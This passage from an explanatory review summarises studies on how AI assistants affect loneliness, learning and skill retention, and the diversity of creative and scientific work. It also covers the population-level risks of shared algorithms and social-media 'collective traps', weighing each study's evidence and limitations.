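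Even so, the two-week ban on AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD, and two weeks after it ended the difference between the groups was 0.16 SD. The treatment group also reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). In daily surveys, the gap between the groups in the number of people they interacted with widened during the ban. The ban did not noticeably change the treatment group's working hours.

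The participants' written answers suggest a reason. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Needing help led to friendly contact, and a convenient source of help removes the need to ask other people. However, only 7.7% of the treatment group's written answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42.3% described little or no change in the participant's social life.

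Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but how many minutes a day they used it made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways. Nobody can randomise how long ago a person signed up, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

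At the follow-up after the ban, the treatment group felt more competent and more in control of their own choices, by 0.18 SD on each measure. Neither difference had been clear when the ban ended, so a study that stopped then would have missed both. The follow-up data are also the weakest. Only 76% of the treatment group and 66% of the control group responded, and the result for control over choices was right at the threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The apparent growth in the loneliness effect, from 0.10 to 0.16 SD, could easily be due to chance.

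The ban had no clear effect on how happy, sad or anxious people felt. At the follow-up, the estimate was an improvement of 0.08 SD, and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.22. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 SD, and the ban experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

### Weaker and conflicting evidence

A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (March 2025) linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less emotional dependence, and linked voice to better wellbeing with brief use but worse wellbeing with long use. The updated report, *How AI and Human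 Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of either the mode or the type of conversation, though the trial is often cited as evidence that chatbots increase loneliness.

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so loneliness could have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the results give little evidence on whether having one makes people lonelier than having none.

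Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, give some evidence on whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first, from a year-long survey of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that participants answered four surveys, four months apart, and that between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

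The second link, from chatbot use to later loneliness, appeared when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection. Feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use on the broader measure. The surveys asked about breakups, moves and other major events, which helps rule out some other causes, but a slow decline in someone's health or work could still increase both loneliness and chatbot use. Only 979 people completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

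Other non-randomised studies are just as hard to interpret. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that users of Replika, a companion app, came to write more about relationships on Reddit but also showed more signs of loneliness and depression than comparison groups. In interviews, people often said they had turned to a companion during grief or after a breakup, and those events could themselves explain the distress. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely but also more socially anxious, and that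 social anxiety predicted more loneliness.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of personalisation, added random assignment but lasted only five days. Its 992 participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice every day. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had their answers to a long questionnaire. Each day, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no clear difference to any of these trends.

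People in the first two groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice over the course of the study, but those in the questionnaire group did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which draws on a file of personal data seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a human adviser. The study had no group that used no AI, so it is hard to know whether the chatbot caused the decline. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships might make anyone warier of asking friends for help. The random assignment does support a difference between the groups, most clearly in how comfortable people were asking experts.

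Some studies found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The longest randomised trial here, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gave American students a wellbeing app called Flourish for six weeks. The app has a chatbot, but it also suggests things to do away from the screen, such as complimenting someone. Compared with students on a waiting list, users became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging. Depression and anxiety did not clearly change.

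The trial tested about a dozen outcomes in 486 students. The six main improvements over time had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain statistically significant after the correction that Zhao and colleagues applied to most of their outcomes. The students on the waiting list also knew they weren't getting the app, so expectations may explain part of the difference. Cachia and colleagues disclose that two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and a third holds shares in it.

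### Why the results differ

The randomised studies agree on more than their headlines suggest. People rate warm and flattering chatbots more highly at the time, but neither warmth nor flattery has produced a lasting gain in emotional wellbeing. The later effects researchers have found on people's social lives or general wellbeing have been small on average, at around 0.2 SD or less. The studies conflict mainly over loneliness, and much of that conflict may come from differences in what they compared.

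| Comparison | Approximate AI use | Rating or mood at the time | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold chatbot | 2–3 hours over 4 weeks | Better with the warm one | More attachment; similar loneliness and wellbeing |
| Flattering or neutral chatbot | 12 conversations over 3 weeks | Better with the flattering one | Lower social satisfaction |
| Advice or hobby conversation | 20 minutes | Worse after advice | No clear difference |
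| One day or two weeks without AI | At least 15 minutes a day beforehand | Not measured | Less lonely after two weeks without AI |
| Wellbeing app or waiting list | ½–2 hours over 6 weeks | Not compared | Slightly less lonely with the app |

Zhao and colleagues found that people became less lonely without AI, while Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference in social health between users of warm and cold chatbots. Both findings can be right. A cold chatbot can replace a colleague's help as easily as a warm one can, so comparing warm and cold chatbots would not show the loss of that help.

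The results for Flourish and for companion apps are also consistent with the deactivation experiment. A lonely person with nobody to talk to may feel better after an hour with a companion, while a busy person who asks ChatGPT a question that a colleague could have answered loses a little contact. Flourish also encourages people to seek each other out, which ordinary assistants mostly don't do unless asked. These explanations are plausible, but no trial has tested them by giving similar people a companion, an assistant, a wellbeing app or nothing.

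These trials may also have been too short. A friendship can take months to lapse, and the longest trial lasted six weeks. The only study that followed people for a year was not randomised.

Average effects may also hide harm to the people most at risk. OpenAI found that even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, emotionally expressive conversations made up a large share of use for only a small group. It warned that effects on such a group may not show up in overall trends. Suppose an assistant makes 1% of its users lonelier by 0.5 SD and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.005 SD, and a trial of ordinary users would need about 630,000 people per group to detect it. A trial that recruited only from the affected 1% would need about 63 per group, but researchers would first have to identify them.

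## Skills after the AI is taken away

Suppose a pupil can solve 40% of equations of a certain kind, and each one they work through alone raises that figure by one percentage point. After 30 exercises, the pupil can solve 70%. A classmate who starts at the same level but copies correct answers from an AI assistant hands in better homework but can still solve only 40%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why this harm is invisible while people are using the assistant. The assistant improves the work that people measure, but it replaces the practice that builds or maintains the skill. A test that everyone takes without the assistant can reveal the loss.

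### Practice scores and exam scores

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran this test in high school mathematics. Nearly a thousand pupils at a school in Turkey had four 90-minute sessions during one term. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards the pupils' grades.

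Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor version of GPT-4, with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The approximate scores, out of 100, were:

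| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65 | 32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 SD. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no clear difference to exam scores, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.11 SD to a gain of about 0.08 SD.

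Anyone judging by practice scores would have ranked the ordinary chatbot above books and notes, although it was worse for learning. Asking the pupils would not have corrected this mistake, because those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, but their scores were no higher than the control group's.

Pupils seem to have copied the chatbot's answers rather than learned wrong methods from it. When the researchers repeatedly asked the chatbot for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although pupils who read the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The most common message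 to the chatbot was also a request for the answer. A more accurate chatbot would therefore have improved practice scores without necessarily improving exam results.

Comparing the chatbot with the tutor doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because the tutor also had the teachers' solutions. The error analysis suggests that accuracy mattered less than copying, but a cleaner experiment would have given both versions the same solutions. The exam also came straight after practice, so the results don't show how much either group remembered a month later.

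### Giving up sooner

An assistant might also affect how hard people try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and about half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the correct answers already loaded. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

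| Experiment | Solved without help: AI group | Solved without help: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment screened participants in a way that any test of this kind has to avoid. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so weaker participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment instead used a test given before anyone had the AI. The loss in performance shrank from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The evidence that AI hurts performance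 on fractions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up on them. In the reading experiment, the differences in both performance and skipping were clear.

After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification. Those who asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. That fits the results from the Turkish school, but in this experiment participants chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, even though neither group had any help. The people who ignored the AI were probably different to begin with, in ways the short test at the start did not detect. The same could be true of those who asked for hints.

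Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder afterwards. If so, the effect might fade within an hour or build up over months of daily use. The researchers can't tell which, because their sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and participants did the final problems immediately after losing the AI. Some participants may simply have been annoyed at losing the sidebar, although the control group in the later experiments also lost a sidebar, which held worked examples or test-taking tips.

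### Putting a price on help

If easy access to answers causes the loss of skill, a larger penalty for using help should reduce that loss. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, with 124 people solving logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five clues to the order of six objects, and a correct solution earned one point. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. In the middle phase, one group had no AI. The other two could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object, and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other.

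All three groups improved with practice. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects that people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order is what one would expect if help replaces practice, but the differences could easily be due to chance. In the last phase, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. The experiment was small for this purpose, and 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

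Wu and colleagues put more weight on a different result. They calculated the share of time on each puzzle that a person spent working before first asking for help. People who worked alone for longer improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. This suggests that asking for help after a serious attempt does little damage. However, the researchers did not randomise how long people waited, and someone who enjoys puzzles may both wait longer and learn faster.

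Performance with the AI was also a misleading predictor of performance without it. When the researchers predicted people's results in the last phase from their results in the middle one, the predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who had not. An employer or teacher who judged ability from assisted work could likewise overestimate it.

### Inferring an effect from eleven quarters of homework

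These experiments lasted from minutes to a single term. To study a longer period, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Access to AI was not randomised, and the records don't show who used it, so the researchers relied on two differences in how easily students could use a chatbot.

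The researchers first compared two types of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is harder to give to a chatbot because it requires reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. A weaker year group or a change to the platform should affect both types, so the researchers looked at how the gap between them changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Graph problems serve as the comparison group, like the colleges that did not yet have Facebook in the comparison of colleges.

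Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, but did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably have less freedom to use chatbots.

Spending less time isn't a harm if students have become more efficient, so it helps to compare students who take the ALEKS college placement test under supervision with those who take it at home. The time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems at home but did not change under supervision. If students had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker in both places.

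Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at whether students answered correctly. ALEKS normally chooses questions based on a student's earlier answers, which would distort the comparison, so they used only the one question in 30 that the platform assigns at random. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). Without supervision, they rose by 85%. If students had originally solved 60% of the word problems, and their results on graph problems had stayed the same, they would now solve about 53% of the word problems under supervision and about 74% without it. A college that looked only at unsupervised tests would have concluded that its students were improving.

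The researchers argue that no explanation other than AI easily accounts for the whole pattern. There is strong evidence that students use AI when unsupervised, but weaker evidence that this use made them learn less, because two separate causes could produce the same results. Students' reading could have got worse for some other reason, lowering supervised scores on word problems, while AI use at home masked the decline in unsupervised work. The data on study time and on test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether those who hurried through their homework were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

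### Doctors on days without AI

Experienced professionals already have the skill, so for them the worry is that they will lose it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen. The clinics were part of a trial in which the AI was switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days.

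The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients on days without AI in the three months afterwards. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one patient in 17. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%.

Whether the AI appears helpful depends on which of these rates is the baseline. Compared with days without AI in the same months, it seems to add 2.9 points. Compared with the months before it arrived, detection with AI was 3.1 points lower, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. If using AI on Monday makes a doctor less attentive without it on Tuesday, this spillover makes Tuesday's patients a poor control group.

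The low rate on days with AI is also a reason for doubt, since it would be expected if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The mix of patients may have changed in ways that the adjustments for age and sex did not capture, and busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas. The study had no clinics without AI that could have revealed such a change. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same.

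If AI did cause the decline, loss of skill may be the wrong description. These doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Poor attention might be easier to reverse than lost skill, but patients would be just as badly off in the meantime.

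Other specialists were cautious too. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a later study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study's results as "a reassuring signal". The Polish result justifies a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that AI makes doctors worse.

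### Tutors that raised scores

AI can also improve learning. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used the Gemini chatbot, in a mode designed for teaching, in about half of their lessons. An outside company wrote and ran the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), which Google equates with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries.

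Teachers set the goals of each lesson, wrote the opening questions, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. The trial measured the effect of this whole package, including the tablets and computers, so it can't show how much Gemini contributed. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. By the trial's estimates, a pupil one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, compared with about 0.06 SD for a pupil one SD below it.

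Google's result is compatible with the one from Turkey. The Turkish pupils mostly asked the ordinary chatbot for answers, while only 5% of the conversations in Sierra Leone were mainly attempts to get an answer. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76.4%.

However, an AI tutor that withholds answers doesn't necessarily add to what pupils learn. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who had fallen behind in mathematics already attended extra sessions. In randomly chosen year groups, the sessions switched to exercises on Khan Academy with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, that gave hints but no answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about as much as one would expect from the same exercises without AI.

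The pupils made little use of the tutor. The typical pupil messaged it on a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains probably came from the extra practice, which averaged about 30 minutes a week. Their trial is stronger evidence that pupils ignore an optional tutor than that such a tutor doesn't work.

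Two other projects had encouraging results with adults. *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutors by how much students improve on questions from the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test. Students learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The tutors had no access to the final test, so they could not coach students on its exact questions. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes, where each instructor could design an AI tool for their own course.

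### Help that teaches and help that replaces

The best evidence is for assistants that make the learner do the difficult part. The Turkish pupils whose tutor gave hints avoided the loss that the ordinary chatbot caused, in the only one of these experiments that randomly assigned people to hints or ready answers. The puzzle-solvers who tried longer before asking for help also learned more, though this is only a correlation. Hints seem to prevent harm more reliably than they produce a benefit, since neither the Turkish tutor nor Khanmigo clearly improved on ordinary practice.

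Learners may benefit only if they engage with the hints. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the lesson around the conversation with Gemini, while in Tennessee pupils had to choose to ask Khanmigo for help. The trials differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Khan Academy has since redesigned its website so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice.

When students start using AI and how hard their problems are may also matter. A review of the evidence by Microsoft (2025) recommends that students master the basics of a subject before they use generative AI, and that designers limit copying and pasting. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, in which every student had an AI tutor. For a randomly chosen half of the students, an algorithm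 also adjusted the difficulty of the problems to how they were doing. These students scored 0.15 SD higher in the exam, and the gain came from the choice of problems rather than from better replies by the tutor.

A per-interaction score could capture part of this if a judge checked whether each reply gives away the answer. That check would have separated the two chatbots in Turkey, but not Gemini in Sierra Leone from Khanmigo in Tennessee, because both mostly withheld answers and the difference lay in what the pupils did. The check would also penalise good replies to people who do not want to learn. The same request to solve an equation may come from an engineer who needs only the number or from a pupil who needs to work it out alone.

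## Harms that appear only across a population

An exam taken without the assistant can show that a pupil has lost a skill, but not that a whole class has begun to write alike, because each pupil's work may have improved. It also misses harm to people who don't use the assistant. Following each user for longer wouldn't solve either problem, so researchers have to compare users with one another or compare whole groups.

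### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. They randomly allowed each writer zero, one, or up to five story ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

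Readers rated the stories in the five-idea group 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than those by people working alone. "Useful" meant suitable for the audience and likely to find a publisher. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained little.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the rest of its group, and access to five made it 0.72 points more similar. These increases are small, but the scores of stories by people working alone spanned only 8.1 points. The stories written with access to AI ideas were also more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers built on what they had seen.

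Every writer on a given topic used the same request to GPT-4. Writers who typed their own might have got more varied ideas. On the other hand, the writers couldn't paste GPT-4's text into their stories, as they could have done at home.

An invented example shows how both results can be true at once. Six pupils write a sea story, first alone and then with an assistant, and a teacher marks each story out of 10.

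| Pupil | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A | Shipwreck, 5 | Treasure map, 7 |
| B | Mutiny, 6 | Treasure map, 7 |
| C | Sea monster, 5 | Treasure map, 7 |
| D | Treasure map, 6 | Treasure map, 8 |
| E | Stowaway, 7 | Stowaway, 8 |
| F | Storm, 8 | Storm, 9 |

All six stories get higher marks when written with the assistant. But 6 of the 15 possible pairs then share a plot, so the chance that two stories picked at random have different plots falls from 100% to 60%.

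This loss of variety may not matter much for homework, but it can matter in medical research. Suppose ten research teams are each pursuing a different cure for a disease, and each idea has an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If an assistant leads all ten teams to the same idea, which has a 30% chance of working, each team's chance of success rises from 20% to 30%, but the overall chance of a cure falls from 89% to 30%.

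### Variety depends on how many people use AI

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for what happens as use spreads. Let *x* be the share of people who use the AI. If variety is the chance that two randomly chosen stories have different plots, it equals

(1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*B*,

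where *H* is the variety among stories by people working alone, *A* is the variety among stories by AI users, and *B* is the chance that a story from one group differs from a story in the other. Average quality changes in a straight line as *x* rises, but variety follows a curve. With *H* = 90% and *A* = 50%, the results for two invented values of *B* are:

| Share using AI | Variety if *B* = 80% | Variety if *B* = 95% |
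|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 88% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

In the last column, the first users add plots that nobody else was writing, so variety rises slightly. A company that tested the assistant on 10% of its users would find no loss of variety, even though giving it to everyone would cut variety nearly in half.

Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 answers for each of eight creative tasks under several ways of working. Quality rose most and variety fell most when the final answer came entirely from the AI. Variety fell less when a person and the AI both contributed, but it was still lower than when people worked alone. An AI that drew on several models and personas, and let people develop ideas with it step by step, also preserved more variety. The researchers calculated the results for mixed groups with a formula instead of observing such groups,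 so the results leave out any influence that AI users have on how other people write.

### Do different models give different ideas?

If everyone uses the same chatbot, some loss of variety is unsurprising, and switching between companies' chatbots may not restore it. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork, to 102 people and 22 language models. The models did as well as people or better on individual originality, but their answers were much more alike than people's, even when the researchers compared only models from different companies.

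*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap on 100 open-ended requests from real users. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, independent answers would be. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that offered clearly different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same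 question.

Some of it remains, because pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time still involved a river, though time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Of the two studies, Wenger and Kenett's is stronger evidence that models are unusually alike, because it compares models with people.

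Embeddings can also mislead researchers who look for convergence on real websites. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same Reddit comments to different lengths. With one embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words. That rise is eight times the shift that Liu's earlier study reported among conservative users after late 2022, and the shift disappeared once they accounted for length. Doshi and Hauser's experiment is less exposed to this problem because every story had eight sentences, and Liu and Shu treat its effect as real.

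Not every experiment shows a loss of variety. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports no convergence in students' essays. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review of many experiments, concludes that AI users produce more uniform work in some settings. A single similarity score can also miss changes in variety. In a story-writing experiment, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, when the AI did more of the creative work, individual stories combined more genres, but the stories as a group relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime.

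Convergence also occurs outside writing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players, in which AI feedback improved individual play while players across the platform settled on similar openings.

### Has AI narrowed science?

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers that used AI methods, based on titles and abstracts. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

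To measure the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper into an embedding, drew random batches of papers, and calculated the size of the region each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered a region 4.63% smaller than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which the researchers took as a sign that many people were working on one popular problem without building on each other's results. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and the researchers suggest that this draws scientists away from questions where data are scarce.

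Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. Productive scientists with large budgets may be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain some of the personal gains, although the gains persisted among scientists with similar early careers. AI papers made up 0.75% of the total, and a narrow group of papers makes science narrower only if it replaces broader work. Papers that use any one method, such as electron microscopy, might cover fewer topics than all other papers combined, and their shared technical vocabulary could place them closer together in an embedding.

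One AI tool seems to have broadened research instead of narrowing it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supplied data where there had been none. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins with known structures, but they found no such shift in early drug development. An AI that needs large existing datasets may narrow the range of questions scientists study, but one that supplies missing data can widen it if the lack of data was keeping scientists away.

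### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If they all switch to one model that wrongly rejects only 5%, each employer makes half as many mistakes, but all ten now reject the same 50 of every 1,000 qualified applicants. The change would be less extreme in practice because real employers' mistakes already overlap, but an audit of any one employer would still show only that its error rate had fallen.

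Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared model can hurt the employers too. Take two firms that want the same outstanding candidate and are equally likely to choose first. A firm that relies on its own judgement picks her half the time if she is still available. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, but when it misjudges her it usually does so badly, and ranks her second only 2% of the time. With these invented numbers, each firm's chance of hiring her is:

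| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| The algorithm | 52.5% | 36% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But once both have switched, each has a 36% chance instead of 37.5%. The second firm used to correct some of the first firm's mistakes, and now it repeats them. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm and never fails suddenly.

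The loss in this example is small, and such losses may often be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of total welfare in a different model of hiring and finds no grave risk, but leaves the question open for other models of shared algorithms. But total welfare can stay almost unchanged while the burden shifts onto a few people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) therefore measured *outcome homogenisation*, the tendency for the same people to get bad results from every decision-maker. They found that training separate models on shared data made this worse, while building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects.

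### Products that people use but wish did not exist

Other people's use can also change what it costs to abstain. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told the students that their choices could be carried out for real money. Active users' average answers were:

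| What would happen | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only this user leaves | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| This user leaves after others at the university get offers to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave, including this user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row, which is the usual way to estimate what a product is worth to its users, suggests a large benefit, while the last row suggests a loss. The researchers explain the difference by what each row compares. The first compares using TikTok with being left out while everyone else uses it, and the last compares using TikTok with a campus that has no TikTok. If using it is worth −$24 to a student and being left out is worth −$79, the student will demand $55 to leave but would still prefer a campus without TikTok.

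Among active users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram would pay for everyone to leave, so the average for Instagram obscures the fact that most would not. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports higher shares among students who didn't use the apps, with 83% of non-users of TikTok and 56% of non-users of Instagram willing to pay something for a general shutdown. When the researchers asked about map apps, the value of having them around stayed clearly positive, so a general dislike of technology is a poor explanation.

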